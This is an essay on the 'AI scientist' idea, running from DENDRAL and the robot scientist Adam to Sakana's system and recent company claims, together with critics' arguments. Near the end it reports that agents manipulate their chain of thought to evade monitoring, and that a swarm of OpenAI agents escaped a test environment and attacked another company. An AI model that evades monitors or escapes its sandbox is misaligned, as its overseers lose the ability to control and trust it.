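# The "AI scientist" narrative: what is promised, what has failed, and why critics call it counterproductive

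## What an "AI scientist" is and where the idea came from

An AI scientist is a computer system that its makers say can carry out the whole research cycle, from choosing a question and forming a hypothesis to doing the experiment, analysing the data and writing the paper, without a person directing each step. Computer scientists have worked on versions of the idea since the 1960s, but the phrase became common in August 2024, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI released a system called The AI Scientist. The "AI scientist narrative" is the public story that such systems, or some future artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work), will make scientific discoveries in place of human researchers. Critics say this story is wrong about both the software and science, and that it holds back better uses of machine learning. Other researchers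 want a more modest "co-pilot", an AI that does parts of the research while people choose the problem, judge the results, or both.

### Predictors, assistants and whole-cycle systems

"AI for science" covers three quite different sorts of software, and arguments go wrong when people slide from one to another.

A predictive model answers one kind of question very well. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids, and its public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) does not count such a predictor as a scientist, however valuable its predictions, because people picked the problem, the training data and the measure of success. An assistant does single tasks on request, such as finding papers, debugging code or drafting a paragraph. Only the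 third sort, the system meant to run the whole cycle, is an AI scientist.

A journal editorial, *Editor's view*, discusses AlphaFold under a heading about human scientists being "no longer crucial for discovery", then reports that two humans, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In *The AI Scientist*, a lesson in an online course, Bergstrom and West distinguish much more sharply between the work of their colleague David Baker, which they praise, and Sakana's system, which they call "merely hype". Baker, who shared the same prize, led a group that used a model to design proteins that do not occur in nature, then made those proteins in the laboratory to see whether the model was right. Bergstrom and West's praise is more for that laboratory check than for the type of software.

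King, who has built robot scientists since the early 2000s, would reserve the name "AI scientist" for machines that form hypotheses, test them and revise their beliefs. By that definition, the first AI scientist is King's own, and he puts Sakana's system in a lesser class. But *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) and most other recent papers apply the term to any system that is claimed to automate the full workflow.

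### From DENDRAL to Sakana

The idea of an AI scientist goes back to DENDRAL, a program that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started at Stanford in 1965. Lederberg was working on NASA's search for life on Mars and wanted to identify compounds that were not in any reference library. Chemists do this with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments and sorts them by mass. They then work out which molecule would break that way.

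DENDRAL automated the work of inferring a molecule's structure from its measured fragments. In *DENDRAL*, their own account of the program, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe an algorithm that lists every arrangement of the given atoms that the rules of chemical bonding permit, each exactly once. The program then shortens the list using rules of thumb, which the team gathered from expert chemists in almost daily sessions, and looks for the candidate that best fits the measured fragments. They credit its success to a narrow problem, a clear measure of success and extensive, specific chemical knowledge. DENDRAL never ran on Mars because NASA froze the design of the Viking mission before any computer fit for space could run it.

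On Earth, DENDRAL worked faster than an expert, with comparable accuracy. But after more than a decade it could still analyse only certain families of compounds, according to the National Library of Medicine's history of the project, *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*. Participants and the popular press had speculated that such programs would replace scientists or physicians, but none did.

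A chemist could inspect every inference DENDRAL made, because each followed from a written rule. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) contrast this with systems built on language models, whose behaviour comes from statistical regularities learned from text. These systems do leave trace logs, full records of what they planned, ran and saw, and the researchers analyse thousands of them. But the logs contain no rule behind each step that a reader could look up and dispute.

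The BACON programs, which Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon described in 1987, tackled a different part of science, finding a law in a table of numbers. BACON looked for ratios, products or differences that stay constant. Given the pressures and volumes of a gas at fixed temperature, for example, such a program will find that their product hardly changes, which is Boyle's law. King makes the modest claim, which seems right, that BACON mattered because it showed that one apparently creative act breaks down into explicit operations. People still had to decide what to measure and type in the data.

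To "close the loop", a system must choose its next experiment, run it and learn from the result. King's robot scientist Adam, which went into service at the end of 2005 and whose main results appeared in 2009, did this for baker's yeast. Adam worked on enzymes that biologists know yeast to possess without knowing which gene encodes them. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, set out the procedure:

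1. Adam took an enzyme with no known yeast gene and looked up the genes that encode it in other organisms.
2. It searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis of the form "this gene makes this enzyme".
3. From a logical model of yeast metabolism it deduced a consequence: yeast lacking that gene should grow differently when a particular chemical is added to its food.
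4. Robot arms mixed the strains and chemicals, up to 1,000 experiments a day, and plate readers tracked growth over about four days.
5. Software compared the growth curves and marked the hypothesis as confirmed or refuted.

Adam formed 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and its experiments confirmed 12. The team verified three of the 12 by hand and found supporting evidence in the literature for six more, which supports Adam's accuracy but perhaps makes those six a little less novel. One conclusion was wrong. Adam's tests agreed with its prediction that a certain gene makes the enzyme glutaminase, but the gene also helps regulate metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast did not include that type of regulation, so Adam could not consider this explanation.

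In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano (2021) called for "AI Scientists" able to do research autonomously and "win a Nobel Prize by 2050", with the prize as a symbol of the level of discovery. They would work by brute force, generating and testing as many hypotheses as possible, including unpromising ones, since some great discoveries rest on dull ones that nobody would have funded. Kitano anticipated the objection that science depends on asking the right question, and replied that massive search had beaten human judgement in chess and Go. Kitano also conceded weaknesses in that comparison. A game has a finite set of positions and a perfect record of each, whereas scientific hypotheses have no fixed boundary and the published data contain errors. Most importantly, checking a move takes almost no effort, while checking a hypothesis may take an experiment. Kitano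 thought better automation would make these problems manageable, and much of the present dispute is about whether it has.

Three years later, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented Sakana's system as the first comprehensive framework for "fully automatic scientific discovery", at less than $15 a paper. Lu and colleagues argued that earlier automation had succeeded by restricting the search, as when a materials program explored only a defined family of materials. A language model can write any code, so it might explore anything, at least where the experiment runs on a computer. The first version was restricted too, because a person had to supply a working code template for it to modify, such as a script that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The coding assistant it relied on could fix 18.9% of the real software problems in a standard test, a rate that Lu and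 colleagues called remarkable at the time. A later version writes its own starting code, and one of its papers passed peer review at a conference workshop.

### One project, from prompt to paper

Most current AI scientists do machine-learning research, so their work is described in that field's vocabulary. An imaginary project could use a puzzle that Luo and colleagues devised for testing these systems. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (say, "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red") sorts rows into "accept" and "reject". A researcher wants a method that learns to sort the rows from examples.

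The researcher has 3,500 rows with the right answers attached, and scores a method by the share it labels correctly. A fixed dataset with a fixed scoring method is a benchmark. A simple method that gets 70% is the baseline, which any new method should beat. The best published result, say 80%, is the state of the art.

Luo and colleagues split each of their small benchmarks into 2,000 rows of training data, 500 of validation data and 1,000 of test data. The method learns from the training rows. The researcher uses the validation rows to choose between versions of it, and the test rows for one final measurement. The separate test matters because luck can make a version look better than it is. Suppose the researcher tries 20 versions, each of which would be right 80% of the time in the long run. On 500 rows, luck typically moves a score by about 1.8 percentage points either way. If the versions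 make their mistakes independently, the luckiest of the 20 will score around 83%, which would falsely appear to beat the state of the art. On the 1,000 test rows, that version will most likely score about 80%. If the researcher had picked it by its test score, no unused data would be left to reveal the luck. Luo and colleagues looked for this kind of error in two AI scientist systems.

An AI scientist is software that carries out a research project. At its centre is a language model, a program trained to continue text. Ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold, sends it a prompt, carries out any action it requests, adds the outcome to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, repeating this until some stopping condition is met. A language model run in this way is an agent. The details below come from *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues,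 2026), which describes the later version of Sakana's system.

The researcher types a prompt asking for a better way to learn hidden rules from rows of shapes. The model proposes several ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan. One is to add a component that counts shapes. The scaffold then searches a database of academic papers for similar work, and the model refines its proposals based on the search results.

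Then the model writes a script, and the scaffold runs it. If the script crashes, the scaffold stores the error message and marks the attempt as buggy, and the model may later try to repair it. Working attempts branch into variations, forming a tree. The project moves through a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments and finally ablations, in which the system removes one component at a time to learn what each contributes. Other models review the work. One comments on the code, another checks the graphs for missing labels or misleading axes, and at the end of each stage a model picks the most promising branch to carry forward. The scaffold stores the plans, scores and criticisms as memory, because a language model keeps nothing between calls except what the scaffold includes in the next prompt.

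Suppose the counting component reaches 82%. The model then uses its notes and graphs to fill in a conference paper template section by section, and runs up to 20 rounds of searches for papers to cite. Finally, an automated reviewer, also a language model, writes five reviews and a verdict.

A language model makes almost every judgement in this chain. The exception is the Python interpreter's check, which shows only that the script ran, not whether it tested the idea in the paper. King makes the same point about AI scientists in general, noting that every link between the stages can fail and that a flawless statistical analysis can answer the wrong question.

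### What "autonomous" can mean

Research includes picking the problem, running the experiment and judging the result, and such a system may have done some of these on its own but not others. King grades autonomy on a single scale, based on how much people still do.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculates or searches on request | Everything else |
| 1 | Completes one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task and interpret the result |
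| 2 | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses | Select, approve and step in repeatedly |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments within a fixed question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4 | Poses its own sub-questions within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources and review points |
| 5 | Finds important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery itself |

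Adam fits level 3. It ran its own experiments and drew its own conclusions, but people had chosen the question and built the model of yeast. King calls this autonomous discovery. Kitano called Adam "highly automated, but not autonomous", because humans had designed the problem and the process in detail. They agree on what Adam did but disagree about whether autonomous discovery includes choosing the problem.

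Sakana's system is harder to place because its level depends on how people use it. For the workshop trial, people prompted it with the workshop's theme, and it produced the ideas, code and text without human edits. But people filtered the outputs at each stage and chose which three manuscripts to submit, checking among other things that the code did what the idea required. Lu and colleagues reply that the same three papers would have existed without the filtering, only among many others and at greater total cost. That is a fair point about the writing, but telling the sound papers from the rest is also research, and people did that. This puts the trial nearer to level 2 than the software alone might suggest.

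Other products divide the work between AI and people differently. Luo and colleagues describe Carl and Zochi, two systems for computer science research in which a human expert must approve the output at three checkpoints. Robin, a system for biomedicine, proposes drug candidates and analyses the data, while human researchers do the laboratory experiments.

A high level on King's scale does not guarantee good work. King notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce trivial or false results. In August 2026 he still judged that no system matched the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. Even writers who welcome the trend expect people to keep a role at the start and end of the process. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey published on 4 December, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to take over large-scale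 exploration and execution while researchers continue to frame the problems and answer for the results. Kitano doubted that anyone could remove people entirely, because somebody owns the machine and what the owner wants will influence what it looks for.

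## The case for autonomous AI scientists

Advocates of autonomous AI scientists usually start by pointing to a shortage. King writes that science must become far more productive to deal with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and future pandemics, and that AI is the only feasible way to achieve this. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by cosmologists, argues that human attention is scarce because science now produces more to read and check than people can manage. If that scarcity is what holds science back, software that supplies skilled attention cheaply and around the clock should bring more discoveries.

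### Reading and searching at scale

The simplest argument for autonomous AI scientists is that they can search more papers than people can read. In 1986 Don Swanson connected papers on fish oil and blood viscosity with papers on blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had linked the oil to the disease. King takes this as a sign that the literature already contains new hypotheses that go unnoticed because nobody can read all of it. A system that can search millions of papers is an obvious tool for finding them. Swanson's link was still only a hypothesis, though, and testing it requires patients and time.

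Jimenez and colleagues make a similar argument about theories. Gravity alone has enormous families of possible theories, and physicists explore only the few that seem promising intuitively. The group imagines a team of agents exploring many more, with one proposing models, another looking for inconsistencies, a third testing predictions against data and a fourth coordinating the work. Some of the group's members have built a system like this, called Denario. In one demonstration, they asked it for the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of "ghosts", unphysical components that make a theory unstable, and it found them on its own. This is a good result, but the setting was favourable because people posed the question and a physicist can check a proposed symmetry with algebra, which is much quicker than conducting a new survey of the sky.

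Jimenez and colleagues do not expect such systems to make leaps like Newton's or Einstein's. They think that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers only explore the "adjacent possible", a term they borrow from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman for whatever people could reach by extending and recombining what they already know. This is the most persuasive part of their case, because an AI scientist would then only have to be competent at incremental work. But they leave it to people to decide which possibilities matter, which makes their AI scientist rather close to a co-pilot.

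King adds two reasons why science should suit machines better than most human work does. Scientific problems have a narrow context, so a system that studies yeast can ignore politics. And nature doesn't try to deceive the experimenter, as a rival in business or war may. The second reason applies only to systems that do experiments. A system that learns from papers depends on their authors, who make mistakes and sometimes exaggerate.

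### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei made the boldest forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and has worked in biology and neuroscience. He prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI and describes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine will make the progress that people alone would have made in 50 to 100 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

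A common objection is that AI can analyse biological data but cannot improve it. Amodei answers that he has in mind a "virtual biologist", which would design experiments, run them through robots or human assistants, and invent new ways to measure things. His argument for the size of the gain goes roughly like this:

1. About one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
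2. The supply of these discoveries depends mainly on talent. The same few people often make several of them, and many came later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
3. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them in parallel.
4. Powerful AI would amount to a huge supply of talented researchers, and could therefore raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

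Amodei predicts less than a hundredfold gain because cells and animals take time to grow and because some discoveries have to wait for others. He does not expect clinical trials to prevent the gain he forecasts. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a big study. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

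The argument depends mostly on its second step, and the evidence for that step is thin. Scientists who succeed repeatedly may be more talented, but success also brings them money, staff and good students. CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity partly because everybody now knows how it turned out. In the 1980s it was one of many unexplained oddities, and even a brilliant reader would have had to guess which to pursue.

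The forecast also depends on the rest of biology keeping up. If major discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. Ten years then bring 55 years' worth of progress, which only just reaches the bottom of Amodei's range. He avoids this problem by assuming that almost everything else follows from the major discoveries.

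Amodei describes all of this as guesswork. The timeline also starts only when powerful AI arrives, which in 2024 he thought could happen as early as 2026. More recently, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still put it perhaps one or two years away, or considerably further.

### OpenAI's two deadlines

OpenAI has set target dates for automating research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an October 2025 livestream that it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the second goal to mean original research from start to finish. The company announced the dates along with a $1.4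 trillion plan for computing power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, though that money is for AI in general, not only research.

A week or so later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) forecast "very small discoveries" by AI in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In mathematics this proved too cautious, since AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026. OpenAI also made the bolder estimate that its systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%", based on their results in difficult intellectual competitions. But researchers, unlike competitors, have to find their own problems and don't know in advance whether those problems have answers.

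By March 2026 the automated researcher was OpenAI's "North Star", according to Heaven's (2026) *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagined "a whole research lab in a data center". But The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reported that he would not let the systems he was using at the time "take the reins" on a complex design, though they could finish in a weekend experiments that had once taken him a week of coding. In June OpenAI softened its 2028 goal, saying it believed it "may" have a significant fraction of its research done by AI "in tandem with" its own researchers, a goal it could meet with people still running every project.

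On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company supported the claim with detailed figures on its own staff's use of agents. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000.

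Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the 3.1 figure as days of research "output", which overstates what it measures, because an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that solves the problem. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (eWeek) interprets the figure better, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

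OpenAI's data on success are more useful. Between January and July, agents succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths, although an AI classifier did the grading and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running trained models).

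So OpenAI has an intern by its own modest definition. That definition corresponds to level 1 or 2 on King's scale, where people define the tasks and judge the results. Kahn describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and need much less supervision. Agents that finish increasingly long assignments may reach that point, but they would also have to become good at choosing assignments, a task that OpenAI's researchers have so far barely handed over to them.

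### Anthropic's claim that Claude can "run the work"

Anthropic made its strongest claim about a product that already existed. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company's staff said Claude could help with life sciences research, but warned customers against letting it run "open-loop", without people. On 30 June Zubair Jandali, who leads the company's healthcare and life sciences marketing, told an audience that Claude could now "run the work, not help with it" (Buntz, 2026). The new product, Claude Science, has a coordinating agent that assigns tasks to specialist agents, connections to more than 60 databases and other tools, and a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations.

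Jandali argued by analogy with programming. Programmers used to ask a model for pieces of code, and many now leave an agent to work until it meets some condition. Jandali said science is also a loop, in which scientists run an experiment, analyse the data and ask the next question. He said the delay is in the analysis, which happens at a computer. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay, which gives the slowness of cells, animals and patients as a main reason not to expect even faster progress. If analysis takes a fifth of a project's time, doing it instantly shortens the project by a fifth. To run the work in Jandali's sense, Claude would also have to notice its own mistakes. This is easier in programming, because programmers can run the code and see whether it passes its tests.

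Amodei was more careful at the same event. He agreed with the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, a prominent sceptic, that biology is much messier than computer chips, but thought AI could help make sense of it. Asked whether AI would become a general scientific collaborator, he said "We don't know for sure" and that he saw "the beginnings of it". Critics dispute some of the biological evidence.

Anthropic is also spending money on the idea. In April it paid roughly $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person company that makes AI tools for planning drug development. It has also started its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases, but hasn't explained what it would do with a promising candidate. Buntz sees the programme largely as a way to win credibility with the drug companies that might buy Claude Science. Jimenez and colleagues note that the European Commission and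 several national governments are also drawing up strategies for AI in science.

### The system that passed peer review

These company figures mostly concern parts of research. The main example of automating the whole cycle is Sakana's system, which Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026.

The scaffold works on several branches of its tree of experiments at once and gives each attempt up to an hour to run. With a fixed probability it picks a failed attempt to repair. Otherwise it asks a language model to choose the most promising working attempt and builds on that. One run studied shortcuts, where a neural network learns an easy clue instead of the real pattern. The system made a set of handwritten digits whose colours hinted at the answer, then tested whether slowing down part of the network's learning would stop it from relying on colour. In later attempts it adjusted the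 strength of the slowdown, fixed a crash, moved on to photographs of faces and birds, and varied the method's components to see which ones mattered.

To grade such papers in bulk, Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer and compared its decisions with those made at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. For comparison with human reviewers, they used an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, that measured how well reviewers agree with each other. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so guessing scores about 50%.

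| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accepted papers it would reject | Rejected papers it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 17% | 45% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 17% | 52% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test because the model could not have memorised decisions made after its training ended. Lu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs about as well as people. Its balanced accuracy is similar, but it makes the opposite mistakes. Human reviewers rejected about half of the good papers, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the bad ones. The conference had rejected 56% of the papers in the 2025 sample. At these rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 66 of every 100 papers, including 29 that the conference had rejected. A reviewer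 this lenient may still be useful for comparing systems, but it is poorly suited to deciding which papers to accept.

Lu and colleagues had the AI Scientist write papers with a series of underlying models released up to mid-2025, then used the automated reviewer to score them. Papers from newer models scored higher, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Scores also rose when the system could make more attempts per paper. On average, papers from the most recent models scored close to the borderline for a conference workshop.

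Advocates rely heavily on this result because, if it holds, Sakana's system gets better whenever somebody releases a better language model, with no new idea about how to do science. But that requires the scores to track scientific quality. Lu and colleagues checked their reviewer against papers written by people, and newer models may earn higher scores from it partly by writing more smoothly. Each point on their graph is also the average of only three or six papers.

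In its one test with human judges, the Sakana AI team submitted three hand-picked AI-generated papers in 2025 to an ICLR workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which collects interesting failures. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the three papers, about a training method that had not worked as hoped, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's threshold and higher than 55% of the human-written papers, according to Sakana AI. The other two papers fell short of the threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the first paper. The team withdrew it because it had decided beforehand to withdraw any accepted paper, since researchers had not yet agreed on rules for publishing such work.

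The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions and the main conference 32%, and the team's own reviewers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. If the three papers were as good as the workshop's usual submissions, two acceptances would have been the most likely result, but there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of one or none. The trial therefore shows that such a paper can pass review, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen.

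The team also found mistakes in the system's work. The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* reports that in one case the system credited the LSTM, a well-known network design, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow, though Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had introduced it in 1997. Lu and colleagues list more serious faults, including naive ideas and code that does not correctly implement the paper's main idea. King, who favours AI scientists, calls the insights of the original version largely incremental and closely tied to the code it started from.

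### Whether the flaws are those of early versions

Sakana says these are the faults of an early system, and that once a new capability in machine learning begins to work, it becomes "superhuman surprisingly soon". Lu and colleagues make a slightly more cautious version of this argument in *Nature*, citing a finding that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, AI would go from one-hour tasks to 35-hour tasks in about three years. AI's major proofs in 2026 are good evidence for this optimism, but mathematicians can have a computer check a proof, and most scientists have no comparable way to check their results.

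Amodei quotes an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take humans about four hours with 50% reliability. Newer models do better, but failures compound over long projects. If a study consisted of five such tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time, unless something caught the failures along the way. For the forecast to hold, AI must therefore get better at checking work as well as doing it. This is why Jimenez and colleagues want separate agents for criticism and verification, and why Claude Science has a reviewer. These checkers would have to be better than an automated reviewer that accepts half of the papers a conference rejected.

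Lu and colleagues say that AI has remained easy to fool and overconfident when wrong, despite progress, and that these problems could keep people from trusting systems like theirs. They do not claim that bigger models will fix every weakness, and they think it is unclear how far AI can produce ideas that resemble the great conceptual leaps of science. King also sees unsolved problems, although he believes that work towards a Nobel-quality AI discovery by 2050 is ahead of schedule and that engineers can already automate each component of science. He thinks they still need to integrate the components. He also thinks they need to build systems that can invent new concepts and tell a failed theory from a failed experiment, which seems much harder than integration.

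### Risks the advocates accept

Jimenez and colleagues take the dangers seriously enough to warn that science will "break" if its institutions do not adapt. They describe six problems:

- Agents with access to chemical, biological or hacking tools could make it easier to cause serious harm.
- Agents that control laboratories could act outside the limits people set for them.
- Machines can write plausible papers faster than people can assess them. False results then enter the literature, and later models learn from them.
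- Research groups that all consult the same models may drift towards the same methods.
- People who let AI do the hard thinking may lose the expertise on which original ideas depend.
- AI that helps to build better AI could outrun its makers.

King adds that AI scientists could concentrate scientific power in a few hands. He also points out that a wrong command to a laboratory robot is worse than a false sentence because it can damage equipment or endanger people.

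The group proposes, among other remedies, a machine-readable record of what AI contributed to each paper, with code that others can rerun, and explicit human authorisation before an AI starts any physical experiment. They admit that nobody yet knows how to make authorisation workable in a busy laboratory. Authorisation also weakens the argument from scale, because a thousand agents that need a person's approval for each physical experiment will spend much of their time waiting.

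The sharpest warning has come from inside OpenAI. Kahn describes an essay about the dangers of accelerating AI research that Pachocki published on the day the company announced its research intern. One way to supervise an agent is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki wrote that this was becoming less dependable because advanced models can manipulate that text and sometimes complete complex tasks without producing any. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on safety standards. But he saw the need to build defences against dangerous AI as the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly, an argument Kahn calls circular. OpenAI had already paused some training of its newest models that summer, after a swarm of its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

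## The case that the narrative is counterproductive

Pachocki's warning is about AI systems that can do research. Other critics say the story about AI scientists is already doing harm, whether or not the systems ever live up to it. Channing and Ghosh (2025) make this charge most directly in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, though they praise AlphaFold and think AI already helps scientists read the literature and manage data. Burns (2025) is much harsher in *The Silicon Illusion*, writing that AI as scientists currently use it "obscures more than it reveals".

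Channing and Ghosh argue that social problems often hold AI back more than technical ones do. Scientists store data in incompatible formats and get little reward for sharing it, and many institutions cannot afford enough computing power. They list the "AI Scientist Myth" among these problems. Both work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Ghosh announced the paper there alongside the launch of Hugging Science, a programme for shared scientific tools. They declare this interest. Their employer would benefit if funders decided that science lacks shared infrastructure, though that does not make their argument wrong.

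Channing and Ghosh released the first version of their paper on 8 September 2025 and the last of three revisions on 23 December. The journal *Patterns* published the peer-reviewed version in 2026. Between the first version and the published one, they replaced most of their argument against the "AI scientist" myth.

### Four reasons from September 2025

Channing and Ghosh originally gave four reasons for calling the story counterproductive:

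1. People who wait for AGI to solve scientific problems put off work that present methods could do.
2. The story makes human expertise look less valuable than it is.
3. It reduces scientific practice to something much simpler than what scientists do.
4. It leaves out that science aims at human understanding.

To establish that the narrative is counterproductive, a critic has to show that it is misleading and that believing it leads people to do worse science or less of it. Channing and Ghosh argue mainly that it is misleading.

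Present methods could do more. Channing and Ghosh's best example is CASP, a recurring contest in predicting protein structures. Its organisers set a clear problem and scored every entry the same way, which gave a whole field a shared goal and helped make AlphaFold possible. Channing and Ghosh want similar contests for calculations that slow down several sciences at once, such as solving the equations behind weather, fusion plasmas and aerodynamics. They also point to more mundane obstacles. People spent 329.5 hours harmonising nine files from a cancer imaging archive, and a shared format would have saved most of that time.

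But the argument also requires that people are waiting, and Channing and Ghosh do not show this. Good evidence would be a dataset that nobody built, or a grant that a funder refused, because somebody expected AGI to make it unnecessary. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, by Blekhman, describes a company that is not waiting. Capable's thesis is that AI will accelerate drug discovery, but only one of the six modules in its platform designs drugs with AI. To save time, the company also built its own facility for animal tests, obtained protocols with advance approval and kept veterinarians on standby. This supports Channing and Ghosh's view that the bottlenecks are mostly not in the AI, but it also shows that people can believe in AI and still spend their money on the bottlenecks.

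In the first version, Channing and Ghosh also treated AGI as remote. AI's mathematical proofs since then do not amount to AGI on most definitions, but a reader in late 2026 cannot assume AGI is still remote. The argument about waiting does not depend on that assumption. If a laboratory needs five years to measure how thousands of proteins behave, a far better AI that arrives in the third year will still need those measurements. Waiting makes more sense for software, since agents may soon write in a week what would take a programmer months today.

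The evidence on expertise is weaker. Channing and Ghosh supported the phrase "disappointing to actively harmful" with a case study of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments to doctors. The system did not form hypotheses or run experiments, so it was not an AI scientist. The case is a fair warning that companies can oversell AI to professionals, but it provides little evidence about agents built on language models. For the claim that human expertise remains essential, they cited a 2024 *New Scientist* article headlined "Human scientists are still better than AI ones – for now", which will become outdated as AI improves.

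The companies' own records support the point better, since both Sakana AI and OpenAI still relied on people to check or rescue their systems' work. But a company can rely on experts while telling a story that makes them sound dispensable. An advocate could also reply that easier analysis makes people who can tell good questions from bad ones more valuable.

That reply assumes that somebody will keep training such people. The bioethicists Hosseini, Murad and Resnik warn in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (2026) that automating routine tasks could weaken the training of future scientists, according to The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research*. This seems to me the more serious worry about expertise, because it would apply even if the agents worked well. But this worry is about using AI scientists, and the narrative matters here only so far as it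 encourages people to use them too early or too much.

The narrative oversimplifies how science works. Diagrams of AI scientists run from idea to experiment to paper, whereas real projects often go backwards, as when an odd reading reveals a broken instrument or suggests a better question. Adam's mistake about glutaminase came from a simplified model of yeast. But every successful automation of research, including DENDRAL, has simplified something. Simplifying does harm when people forget what the designers left out, for instance when they accept a result that nobody has tested.

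Channing and Ghosh later defined scientific discovery as "generating new explanatory understanding of natural phenomena". By that definition, a system that only predicts cannot discover anything, however good its predictions. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and an advocate need not accept the definition. Aspirin relieved people's headaches for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. An AI might also find explanations that people can then learn. The objection is strongest in basic research, where scientists usually want an explanation.

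### The revised argument

By December 2025 Channing and Ghosh had removed Watson, the *New Scientist* article and their sources on AGI from their paper, and its passage on the myth no longer mentioned waiting for AGI. They now criticise products and plans from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, saying these systems mostly search and summarise papers and generate hypotheses from existing text. Channing and Ghosh think discovery consists of testing a hypothesis by experiment, refining it and working out the mechanism, which such systems largely don't do. They expect research that produces new data to look less valuable, and money to go to tools that retrieve information when other tools could do more for discovery.

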